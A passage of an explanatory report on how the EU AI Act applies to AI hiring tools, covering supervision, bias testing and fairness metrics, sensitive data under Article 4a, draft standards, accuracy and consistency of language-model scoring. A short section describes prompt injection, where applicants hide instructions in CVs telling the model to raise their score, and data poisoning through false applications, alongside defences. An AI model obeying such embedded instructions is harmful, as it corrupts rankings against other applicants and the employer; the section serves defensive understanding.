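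Sometimes a general-purpose agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody explicitly gave it. Schnurr argues that Article 25(1) is poorly suited to this because it assumes that someone deliberately changed the system's purpose. The problem is smaller in hiring than it first appears, because a manager who tells an agent to "find us a driver" has given it a recruitment task, even if the manager never asked it to rank people. The case is harder when an agent told to clear the HR department's inbox starts rejecting applicants. Nobody chose to use it for recruitment, but the employer gave it access to the applications and the ability to answer them.

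### When the AI Office supervises

National market surveillance authorities supervise most hiring systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 75(1), as the European Parliament and Council amended it in 2026, the AI Office also has exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company or group developed both the model and the system
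- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

The first group has exceptions, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but none for employment. For both groups, the AI Office supervises the provider. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

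| Hiring system | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises a separate employer that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own chatbot, with hiring among its intended uses | AI Office | National authority |
| A vendor's screening product built on an unrelated laboratory's model | National authority | National authority |
| An employer's own system built on another company's open-weight model | National authority | No separate employer |
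| A ranking function built into a designated professional network | AI Office | National authority |

If a laboratory's usage policy excludes hiring and an employer becomes the chatbot's provider by using it for hiring, supervision of that system probably passes to a national authority, because the employer did not develop the model.

Central supervision makes sense for a widely used chatbot, since one fault could affect applicants in every member state, but it divides responsibility for investigating a single shortlist. If the Belgian authority suspected that the chatbot ranked women lower, it could investigate the logistics firm but would have to ask the AI Office to examine the chatbot's maker. Its request must include well-founded reasons for suspecting a breach. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and the firm may have filled the job by then.

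## Data quality and testing for bias

Whoever counts as the provider of a hiring tool must ensure that the data used to develop it are good enough and examine them for bias. Article 10 of the AI Act sets out these duties, and Articles 9 and 15 add others on testing and on systems that learn from their own results. All three articles will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, but the new Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data in bias tests, already applies.

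### What Article 10 requires of the data

A developer trains a model on training data, uses validation data to adjust it and choose between versions, and measures its performance on test data it has not seen. *Article 10*, the European Commission's online text of the amended article, requires all three to be relevant to the system's purpose and "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as possible. The Commission's non-binding summary on the same page omits these qualifications and calls for data that are "free of errors", a standard that no large collection of real CVs could meet.

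Whether data are representative depends on where and on whom employers will use the tool. A model trained on the CVs of American office staff would be poorly suited to warehouse applicants in Antwerp, some of whom have Polish forklift permits or write Dutch as a second language. Matching the make-up of past applicants may not be enough. If 10% of them were women, a test set of 500 CVs would contain only 50 from women, too few to measure the tool's errors for women reliably. The vendor could add CVs from women, because Article 10 allows a combination of data sets to meet the requirement that data be representative.

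Article 10(2) lists what the provider's data practices must cover. Besides the origin and preparation of the data, the list includes:

- the assumptions about what the data measure
- an examination for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits
- appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- any gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to close them.

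Article 10's item on assumptions may be the most important one for hiring. A model learns to predict a label, such as "hired" or "rejected". Recital 67, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, extends the quality criteria to labels. A "rejected" label can accurately record what a recruiter did in 2019 and still be a bad measure of whether the applicant could drive a lorry. A vendor that uses such labels assumes that past recruiters judged well, and Article 10 requires the vendor to address that assumption.

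### Risk management and feedback loops

Even with good data, a ranking can be biased by the scoring weights or by the instructions given to a language model. Article 9 therefore requires the provider to test the system itself before sale, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. If the provider chose the metrics after seeing the results, it could pick whichever made its product look best.

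The provider must also judge that the risk left after its corrections is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for Article 9 would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it specifies no acceptable levels.

A feedback loop arises when a system's results become its later training data. Suppose the logistics firm's tool retrains every month on the people the firm has hired. The recruiter reads only the applications at the top of the list, so a group with low scores gets few interviews and few jobs. The next version is then trained on even fewer successful examples from that group and may score the group lower still, whether or not any recruiter is prejudiced.

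Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they go on the market to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Providers must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. For example, they could send the recruiter a small random sample of low-ranked applicants every month, so that the tool can learn about people it would otherwise have missed. A vendor that releases a retrained version once a year might argue that its product does not "continue to learn", but it would still have to address the loop under Article 10(2), which requires providers to examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

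### No prescribed measure of fairness

None of these articles specifies how to measure fairness or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The provider has to choose the measure and the threshold, and explain both in its technical documentation. Two providers can therefore test similar tools in different ways and both report success. An employer comparing the products should ask for the underlying counts, not just the conclusion. A market surveillance authority can challenge a poor choice of measure or threshold, but it has no figure in the Act to enforce.

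There are good reasons to leave this open. The harm done by missing a suitable candidate or shortlisting an unsuitable one varies by job, and a single figure for every AI system would be arbitrary. But choosing a measure also means deciding whose interests count. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act in effect leaves such questions to standards bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They warn that the standards may be either too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. They also doubt that the standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle these questions alone, or that stakeholders with opposing interests can agree on the answers.

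### Three measures, one shortlist

Vendors and researchers often use three measures:

- The selection-rate ratio divides the share of one group's applicants who are selected by the share of the other's.
- The true-positive rate is the share of a group's qualified applicants whom the tool selects. Equal rates mean that qualified people have the same chance in both groups.
- Precision is the share of a group's selected applicants who are qualified. Equal precision means that a place on the shortlist is equally reliable evidence for both groups.

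Suppose the logistics firm advertises another job and 1,000 people apply. Applicants of foreign origin are in Group B, and everyone else is in Group A. The tool selects 176 people for interview, and experts separately judge which of the 1,000 are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Qualified | 240 | 120 | |
| Selected | 120 | 56 | |
| Selected and qualified | 108 | 48 | |
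| Selection rate | 20% | 14% | Ratio of 0.70 |
| True-positive rate | 45% | 40% | Gap of 5 points |
| Precision | 90% | About 86% | Gap of about 4 points |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that its shortlists are almost equally reliable for both groups, and a trade union could correctly object that applicants of foreign origin are 30% less likely to get an interview.

The measures disagree mainly because the groups differ in the share of applicants judged qualified, which is 40% in Group A and 30% in Group B. There are two ways to calculate the share of a group that is both selected and qualified: multiply the selection rate by precision, or multiply the share qualified by the true-positive rate. Both give the same answer, so:

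selection rate = share qualified × true-positive rate ÷ precision

For Group A, this is 40% × 45% ÷ 90%, or 20%. If the tool had the same true-positive rate and precision in both groups, these terms would cancel out and the selection-rate ratio would be 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Most of the gap in selection rates would therefore remain.

To equalise selection rates, the tool would have to select 80 people from Group B instead of 56. At 90% precision, 72 of them would be qualified, which gives a true-positive rate of 60%, compared with 45% in Group A. If the true-positive rate stayed at 45%, only 54 of the 80 would be qualified and precision would fall to 67.5%. As long as the groups have different shares of qualified applicants, no tool that selects any qualified people can equalise selection rate, precision and true-positive rate at once. In most applicant pools, a vendor therefore cannot deliver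 a tool that is "free of bias" on every measure.

All this depends on how the experts define "qualified". If they required flawless written Dutch for a warehouse job, some capable people in Group B would count as unqualified. The true-positive rates would then miss part of the problem, because they leave out everyone the definition excludes. An employer also learns how well people work only if it hires them, so it cannot calculate a true-positive rate from its own staff records. Someone has to assess a sample of the rejected applicants too, preferably without seeing the tool's scores.

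### When a difference may be chance

Even a fair tool will select the groups at slightly different rates in any one recruitment round. Under a standard two-sided test, a gap of at least six percentage points between groups of 600 and 400 would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time if the underlying selection rates were equal. That is below the conventional 5% threshold, so the gap is statistically significant.

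The same selection rates among 100 applicants would be weak evidence of a real difference between the groups. With 60 people in Group A and 40 in Group B, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about 44% of the time. The rates would mean 12 people selected from Group A and between five and six from Group B, so one or two different decisions could change the gap substantially.

In the full example, the other two gaps are not statistically significant either. The true-positive rates are calculated from only the 360 qualified applicants, so chance would produce a gap of at least five points between them about 37% of the time. The vendor would need nearly five times as many applicants to establish a gap of that size.

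A small employer can therefore rarely show from its own figures whether a tool is biased or fair. Finding no statistically significant difference among 100 applicants is very weak evidence of equal treatment. Vendors are better placed because they can combine results from many customers, though an average over 300 employers can hide a serious problem at one of them. Vendors should report the size of each gap between groups and its margin of error, not just whether it was significant.

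### What the measures mean in discrimination law

These figures can inform both parts of an indirect discrimination case, the disadvantage to a protected group and the employer's justification. The selection-rate ratio is mainly relevant to disadvantage, because it compares outcomes for the two groups. The true-positive rate and precision are more relevant to justification, because they help to show whether the tool finds people who can do the job. An employer that responds to a ratio of 0.70 by pointing to similar precision for both groups is trying to justify the disadvantage rather than dispute it. That may be a good defence, but only if the definition of "qualified" reflects what the job needs.

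Bias tests can also weaken an employer's defence. If the vendor tested the tool without its score for career gaps and found that the ratio rose to 0.85 with no loss of precision, the employer would struggle to argue that the original version was necessary, since a less harmful one was available.

Many vendors use the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for enforcement. The agencies would generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio of 0.70 in the example fails this test. Under the US guidelines, a smaller difference could still count as adverse impact, and a larger one might not count if the numbers were small. If the tool selected seven people from a Group B of 40, the ratio would be 0.875 and the tool would pass, but with five it would be 0.625.

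The rule has no legal force in the EU. The equality directives set no percentage, and the Court of Justice has not adopted one. In its 1999 Seymour-Smith judgment, the Court considered a British requirement that employees have two years' service before claiming unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The Court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men qualified, but added that a smaller disparity could be evidence of discrimination if it was persistent and relatively constant. It left national courts to assess whether the figures covered enough people or merely reflected chance.

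A selection-rate ratio of 0.85 in every recruitment round for five years could be more damaging to an employer than a ratio of 0.70 in one small round. A vendor may use the four-fifths rule as an internal warning threshold, but a European employer can infer little about its legal position from a tool's passing it.

The simplest way to raise Group B's selection rate is to give that group a lower cut-off score, but this treats individual applicants differently because of their ethnic origin, which is direct discrimination unless a narrow exception for positive action applies. It is usually safer to change what causes the gap, for example by removing a criterion the job does not need, correcting bad labels or adding better training data.

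### Sensitive data under Article 4a

Calculating these measures requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The GDPR generally forbids processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, as listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated text of the new article. Sex and age are not among them, so a vendor can test for bias against women or older people under the ordinary data protection rules. Testing for bias by ethnic origin or disability is harder. Guessing ethnic origin from surnames is unlikely to avoid the restriction, because the guess itself reveals a presumed origin.

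Article 4a allows exceptions for detecting and correcting bias. The original Act had a similar provision in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The following six conditions all apply, in addition to the GDPR's rules.

| Condition | Effect on a test of the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The vendor must first consider a test with invented CVs |
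| Technical limits on re-use, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | The vendor replaces names with codes and keeps the data away from other projects |
| Strict and documented control of access | Only authorised testers with a duty of confidentiality see the data |
| No transmission to, or access by, other parties | An employer cannot simply send the vendor a list of applicants' ethnic origins |
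| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A later test may need new data |
| Written reasons in the records of processing | The vendor explains why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do |

The ban on access by other parties makes hiring tools harder to test, because the vendor has the technical knowledge to run the test but the employer deals with applicants. One solution is for the employer to collect the information in a voluntary questionnaire, match it to the tool's scores on its own computers and send the vendor only group totals. It is less clear whether the employer could hire an outside auditor. Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data on a company's behalf is not a "third party", but Article 4a uses the broader phrase "other parties", which might include such a contractor.

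In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, because bias can also result from what a deployer does (recital 9). The logistics firm, for instance, might change the scoring weights and make a previously balanced tool unfair. The extension also lets a laboratory test a general-purpose model before any vendor builds on it. However, Article 4a(2) expressly creates no duty to look for bias, so an employer that does not want to know whether its tool is biased can leave this kind of test to the vendor.

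The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have allowed the processing where it was "necessary". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They accepted a wider permission in principle but wanted to limit it to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They also asked the legislature to keep the original test of strict necessity. Parliament and the Council restored the word "strictly" for both providers and deployers.

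A vendor can test whether a Moroccan name lowers a score by putting different names on invented CVs, which requires nobody's real ethnic origin. Invented CVs are not enough to test whether real applicants of foreign origin lose out because of career gaps, postcodes or mistakes in Dutch, because the vendor would have to guess how common those features are in each group. Sensitive data are therefore much easier to justify for the second test.

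Parliament and the Council made the permission available before the main high-risk duties so that providers could prepare. A vendor can use it now to test a tool it plans to sell after December 2027. The GDPR still requires that applicants be told what happens to their data, and many may decline to state their ethnic origin or health. If those who answer differ from those who do not, the test results may be misleading.

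### Language models trained on data the vendor has not seen

Article 10's data requirements suit a vendor that trains its own model on CVs it has collected. Most vendors that build on a large language model have never seen the model's training text, and the Article 53 documentation is too general to show how that text portrays, for example, Moroccan lorry drivers.

It is unclear how much of Article 10 applies to such a vendor. Under Article 10(6), if a high-risk system is developed without techniques that involve training AI models, the quality rules apply only to the test data. A vendor that only writes instructions for an existing model could argue that it trains nothing. The opposing argument is that the system depends on a trained model, so the rules on training data apply no matter who trained it. That reading is closer to the article's purpose, but it would require vendors to vouch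 for data they cannot inspect. The first reading is more workable, but it leaves the model's training data, which may be the largest source of bias, outside the data rules.

A vendor that fine-tunes a model on past job applications is training it, so at least those applications must meet the requirements for training data. An AI laboratory whose own chatbot counts as a high-risk hiring system knows its training data, but would find it hard to show that text gathered from across the internet is representative of job applicants in Belgium.

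Whichever reading prevails, the vendor can test how the finished system behaves, and Article 9 requires it to do so. Useful tests include:

- **Paired CVs:** The vendor changes only a name or another sign of group membership and compares the scores, a method that researchers also use to audit language models.
- **Group outcomes:** It calculates selection rates, true-positive rates and precision on applications from the kinds of jobs for which it sells the tool.
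- **Possible proxies:** It removes postcodes, career gaps or graduation years and checks whose rank changes.
- **Reading errors:** It checks whether the tool misses foreign qualifications, unusual CV layouts or experience described in imperfect Dutch.

Comparing paired CVs is the cheapest of these tests, but it can make a tool look fairer than it is. If two CVs differ only in the name, any career gap appears in both, so the test cannot reveal that the tool penalises gaps, which may be more common in one group. A vendor that runs only this test has looked mainly for direct discrimination. The vendor also needs to test the whole product rather than the model alone, because the instructions, text-extraction software and cut-off score can all affect who gets an interview. When the laboratory replaces the model, the old results no longer show how the product behaves.

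Public collections of CVs are risky test data because the model may have been trained on them, and it might then do better on them than on new applicants' CVs. A vendor that cannot inspect the training data can reduce this risk by writing new CVs or using recent applications that were never online.

### The draft European standard on bias

prEN 18283 is the draft standard that should turn Article 10's provisions on bias into engineering practice. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias in data and bias from design choices such as the choice of algorithm. A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of data sets and defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete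 and correct.

The most detailed public outline comes from James Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for both drafts. His slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), list chapters on how bias appears, how to manage and assess it, and how to reduce the bias or its impact. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to the part on measures of bias, so in June 2025 the group was still looking for help with the question vendors most need answered.

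The group was not writing a standard for the conditions on sensitive data, which were then in Article 10(5). Davenport explained that these were a conditional permission rather than a requirement, that the committee lacked specific knowledge, and that phrases such as "strictly necessary" were hard to standardise. Vendors will probably have to interpret the conditions, now in Article 4a, without help from the standard.

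CEN and CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report that the two European bodies adopted from international ones, describes several measures of bias, including equal selection rates and equal true-positive rates. But vendors lack guidance on which to use for which purpose. As Davis and Schmidt point out, the existing documents avoid the dispute over what bias is and how to mitigate it properly.

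prEN 18283 may not cover bias that results from a vendor's own specification. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, the standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The entry does not mention bias that the specification itself produces. If a vendor specified that its tool should prefer unbroken careers, the resulting disadvantage for women would come from the specification and so might fall outside the standard. It could still be indirect discrimination, which does not require intent. If the final text leaves such bias out, a vendor could follow the standard and still sell a tool that employers cannot lawfully use.

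Progress has been slow. DIN dates the start of the project to November 2024. The working group reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June. According to CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a working draft of the bias standard circulated in March, and ETUC proposed more guidance on mitigation during a five-week consultation. The standard was still in development in mid-2026. DIN now lists a draft dated November 2026, but this may only be a planned date.

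The timeline of EN 18286, the quality management standard, suggests how long the bias standard's remaining steps could take. The public enquiry on EN 18286 began in autumn 2025 and drew 1,288 comments, and the draft failed to win enough support from national members. It was cited in the Official Journal in October 2026, about a year after the enquiry began. If the bias standard entered its enquiry at the end of 2026 and took as long, vendors could rely on it only around the time the duties begin. A successful enquiry could shorten the process by making a final vote unnecessary, but vendors that wait for the standard before they start testing may have no time left to correct the problems they find.

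## Accuracy, consistency and security

A hiring tool can treat every group alike and still be poor at finding people who can do the job. From 2 December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems with "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to keep them performing consistently throughout their life. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, robustness means withstanding errors, faults and inconsistencies as far as possible, especially those that arise when the system interacts with people or other software. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders' attempts to exploit weaknesses to change the system's use, output or performance.

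Article 15 sets no minimum levels of accuracy, consistency or security. The provider chooses the accuracy metrics and declares them, with the results, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, such as CVs in a language on which the provider never tested the system. "When appropriate", they must also describe how the system performs for the particular groups on whom employers will use it.

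### Why one accuracy figure says little

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the logistics firm and 100 of them are suitable. The ranking tool passes 80 suitable applicants and 90 unsuitable ones to the recruiter. It classifies 890 people correctly, including the 810 unsuitable applicants it rejects, so its accuracy is 89%, compared with 90% for a program that rejects everyone.

The tool is still far more useful than that program or random selection. A recruiter who picked 170 applications at random would find about 17 suitable people, compared with 80 among the 170 the tool passes. But fewer than half of the people the tool passes are suitable.

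The figures also depend on who applies. The table assumes that the tool always passes 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones.

| Suitable applicants among 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants passed | 16 | 80 | 320 |
| Unsuitable applicants passed | 98 | 90 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 89% | 86% |
| Accuracy of rejecting everyone | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| Share of those passed who are suitable | 14% | 47% | 84% |

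Accuracy falls slightly from left to right, while the share of suitable people on the shortlist rises sharply. A vendor that tested its tool on the right-hand group could truthfully declare that 84% of the people it passes are suitable, but an employer with few suitable applicants would find that only 14% were. Employers therefore need the counts behind each percentage and the share of suitable people in the test. For a tool that ranks applicants, they also need to know how far down the list the vendor measured, because a recruiter who reads only the top fifty gains nothing from good results further down.

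An overall figure can also hide a group for whom the tool works badly. If 25 of the 100 suitable applicants trained abroad, the tool might pass only 10 of those 25 but 70 of the other 75, for a total of 80. Reporting such a difference seems "appropriate" for almost any hiring tool, though the Act does not define the word.

### Accuracy is not validity

These calculations assume that somebody knows who is suitable. Accuracy is how often a tool's output matches a reference answer. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what the employer wants to know, usually how well someone would do the job.

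Even the reference answer is open to argument. A driver might count as a good hire because of a clean accident record, a high rating from a manager or two years of service, and these criteria can favour different people. A manager's rating may reflect prejudice, and drivers may leave because of bad shifts. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) compared two ways of dividing candidates into high and moderate fit, one using a measure of text similarity and the other using each language model's own scores. The choice of measure changed the category of about one candidate in ten.

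Many vendors measure a tool's accuracy against recruiters' past decisions because employers already have them. Suppose the recruiters were right about 70% of applicants and a tool reproduces 95% of their decisions. The tool is right when it matches a correct decision or departs from a wrong one. If its disagreements are unrelated to the recruiters' mistakes, the vendor could advertise 95% accuracy for a tool that judges only 68% of applicants correctly (95% × 70% + 5% × 30%).

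Job performance would be a better reference answer, but the firm knows it only for the people it hired. Comparing scores with performance among those people can make a useful tool look weak, because nearly all of them had high scores and so their scores vary little. As with bias tests, someone would also have to assess a sample of rejected applicants.

Personnel psychology, the study of how employers select and assess people, has long dealt with these problems in written tests and interviews. Its usual requirements would apply to a ranking tool as follows:

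1. The employer or vendor analyses the job to establish which skills and knowledge it requires.
2. The vendor shows that the score is reliable, meaning that the same applicant gets much the same result each time.
3. The vendor shows that the score predicts later performance, or that the test closely samples the work itself, as a driving test does.
4. The vendor repeats the check on new people, because a model fitted to one group of employees will look better on them than on others.

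The Act does not mention validity, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy in a way that comes close to it. It tells the standards bodies to treat accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which its maker designed it, and to distinguish this from statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. For a tool sold as a way to find the best drivers, this would require evidence about driving. A vendor might avoid this by describing the task as predicting recruiters' choices, but the tool would then be harder to market, and the employer might be unable to justify it under discrimination law.

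Even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so a vendor that claims to identify good employees with 95% accuracy has almost certainly measured something else.

### Different scores for the same CV

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may give the same résumé different scores on different runs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested this by having models score identical résumés repeatedly. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average score) was close to zero for some models but reached 29.5% for one version of Gemini on an underqualified résumé. With an average score of 50, that would be a standard deviation of about 15 points.

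Newer results show more consistent scoring. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, repeated scores for the same application differed by less than a point on average. This difference hardly matters for an applicant at the top or bottom of the list. But if a recruiter reads only the top fifty applications and thirty applicants score within a point of the cutoff, which of those thirty get read will depend on chance.

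A vendor could truthfully make the same tool look more or less consistent by choosing which statistic to quote. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a study of grading rather than hiring, had three models each score 996 written answers three times. The GPT model had a reliability coefficient of 0.94 for a single run, where 1 is perfect. But its scores matched exactly between runs 36% of the time, with an average difference of 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

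A score can be consistent but wrong. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used a model to predict people's ratings of an experience from what they had written about it. Two runs gave the same prediction 87% of the time, but the predictions matched the actual ratings only 67% of the time. Similarly, a vendor can change a ranking tool's settings to remove most of the randomness, but this may only make the tool repeat one of several possible scores.

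Article 9(6) is the most relevant provision here, because it requires tests that ensure the system performs "consistently" for its intended purpose. A vendor could score each CV several times and use the average, which raised the GPT model's reliability in the grading study from 0.94 to 0.98. The vendor could also tell recruiters which applicants are too close to the cut-off to separate. Both steps would be a small burden compared with the harm to an applicant who misses an interview by chance.

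### Sensitivity to wording and order

A model's scores can also change when someone rewords its instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured this on tasks such as judging summaries and conversations, using a coefficient of variation of 0.10 or less as the threshold for consistency. Several combinations of model and criterion met that threshold on text tasks, and most of the rest stayed below 0.30. Larger models were less sensitive to wording on text tasks. This did not hold when they judged images, where the coefficient ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. This is a reason for caution with tools that score scanned CVs or video as images.

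When a model compares applicants with each other, the order in which it sees them can affect the result. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, cites work by Anghel and colleagues on models whose choice between two answers depends on the order in which they appear. A vendor can present each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. The paper also cites a finding by Hua and colleagues that some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the evaluation method, which may fail to recognise an acceptable answer phrased differently. A vendor should therefore check its test for this error before concluding that the model is at fault.

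The same paper distinguishes two tests that a hiring tool needs. One makes an irrelevant change, such as replacing "drove lorries" with "worked as a lorry driver", and checks that the score stays the same. The other makes a relevant change, such as deleting the driving licence, and checks that the score falls. A tool that gave everyone 70 points would pass the first test, so a vendor that reports only stability has shown little about whether its tool scores candidates accurately.

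Article 15(4) covers these inconsistencies, since they often arise from how people use the system. If recruiters can write their own instructions, Article 9 also requires the provider to consider what they might foreseeably type. The provider could limit the risk by locking the scoring instructions and letting recruiters change only the job requirements.

Applicants' wording is changing too. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* reports that models scored AI-written cover letters alone markedly higher than CVs alone. The gap between high-fit and moderate-fit candidates narrowed to 1.89 points, and widened only to 2.12 when the models scored the letters and CVs together. A tool that a vendor tested on letters from 2022 may therefore separate candidates less well now. Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and reviews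 experience from actual use to find out whether the product needs correcting. Under Article 9, the provider must then assess any new risks that the data reveal.

### Invented facts in summaries

A language model that summarises a CV may add a qualification the applicant does not have, attach a date to the wrong job or turn "applied for a forklift permit" into "holds a forklift permit". Omissions can be just as harmful. If 2% of summaries contained a serious error, this would affect 20 of the logistics firm's 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter who read only the summaries would not notice any of the errors.

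The accuracy duty in Article 15(1) applies to high-risk summarisers as well as ranking tools, but a summariser makes no decisions, so its accuracy cannot be measured by the share of decisions it gets right. The vendor could instead report how many summaries contain a claim that the CV does not support, and how many leave out a required qualification. It should count these separately, because a tool that writes very short summaries will make few unsupported claims but leave out a lot.

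Article 15(4) also requires technical and organisational measures against errors. Linking each statement in a summary to the relevant line of the CV would let a recruiter check it in seconds. A second program could compare the dates and licences in the summary with those in the CV. Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events relevant to identifying risks. For a summariser, it makes sense to keep the exact text the recruiter saw. If the tool wrote a new summary each time someone opened the file, nobody could later establish why an applicant was turned down.

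### Silent model updates

If a vendor rents its model from an AI laboratory, its scores may change even when it has not changed its own software. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, scored the same 1,200 statements from applicants to an undergraduate research programme. The models agreed fairly well on strong statements, but for applicants with total scores below 10, the highest and lowest scores differed by four points or more on average.

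GPT-5.2 also followed the scoring rules more closely than GPT-4o, which tended to score weak statements leniently or inconsistently. An update may therefore improve scoring and still be unfair in the middle of a recruitment round, because applicants scored before and after it would face different standards. An employer should finish a round with the version it started with, or rescore everyone.

To meet the duty of consistent performance in Article 15(1), the vendor can keep a fixed set of CVs and score them again after every update, or every week if the laboratory does not announce updates. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe any changes the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment. These changes could include replacing the model.

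Logs are needed to prove what happened. Under Article 12, they must help identify substantial modifications and support the monitoring under Article 72. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft logging standard, interprets this to mean that it must be possible to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system worked like the version its provider placed on the market. A log of only names and scores would not be enough. The vendor would also need to record the version of the model and the instructions, which it can do only if the laboratory identifies its versions reliably.

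### CVs that try to instruct the model

A language model receives both its instructions and the applicant's CV as text, so it may treat text in the CV as instructions. An applicant can exploit this by adding text addressed to the model, for example telling it to give a higher score. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its output. An applicant is authorised to submit a CV but not to set the score, so the provision probably covers applicants who manipulate their scores this way. It also mentions inputs designed to make a model err. It would not cover an applicant who merely describes ordinary experience in glowing terms. If such a description raises the score too much, the problem is the tool's accuracy rather than its security.

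The vendor can reduce the risk by separating instructions from documents, restricting what the model can do with a CV, and testing the product with manipulated files before sale and after each update. No known method removes the risk entirely. Automatically rejecting every suspicious CV could be unfair to an applicant who used a template without knowing what it contained. It would be fairer to remove the suspicious text, score the rest and let a recruiter look at the original.

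Someone could also influence the next version of a tool that retrains on incoming applications by submitting many false ones. Article 15(5) calls this data poisoning. The provision also covers attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting one applicant's details from a model trained on old CVs.

prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, turns these provisions into measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. It includes requirements for adversarial testing and acceptance criteria, but only about a page on threats specific to generative models. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are still developing, though it leaves an authority to judge whether the vendor's excuse is a good one. The draft does not cover ordinary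 security, such as protecting the database in which the CVs are stored.

### The missing standards on accuracy and robustness

Under the European Commission's request, the accuracy standard must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics and levels, taking account of risks to fundamental rights. The standard should also include metrics for particular kinds of AI system "where justified", but the request does not require any for hiring tools.

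In February 2026, ETUC reported that the working group had completed a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and was about to send it to the Commission before the public enquiry. By July, however, the list of major standards in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg overview, gave Part 2 as transparency and did not include accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the start of new projects on accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5) to 4 August 2026 and shows no draft of either.

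DIN's entry for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title and lists a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the accuracy standard will cover terminology, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", so the standard is unlikely to specify how many suitable drivers a ranking tool must find.

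CEN-CENELEC had aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The logging standard is now forecast to be published a year after its enquiry starts. If an accuracy draft entered its enquiry in January 2027 and took as long, it would be published in January 2028, a month after the duties begin. The text from February may speed up the drafting. But the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

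Vendors of language-based tools may get some help from ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard on evaluating language systems, which was still in development in July. According to ETUC, it explains how to select, apply and interpret suitable metrics. Even without a presumption of conformity, vendors could use the standard to explain their choice of metrics.

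## Experiments on language models that assess applicants

The AI Act does not require vendors to test their hiring tools for bias until December 2027, but researchers have been running such tests on language models for several years. Most studies give a model the same application under different names and compare the results. Some found that models favoured White or male applicants, and others that they favoured women and ethnic minorities. Two studies from late 2026 found almost no difference overall.

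### How a paired-CV test works

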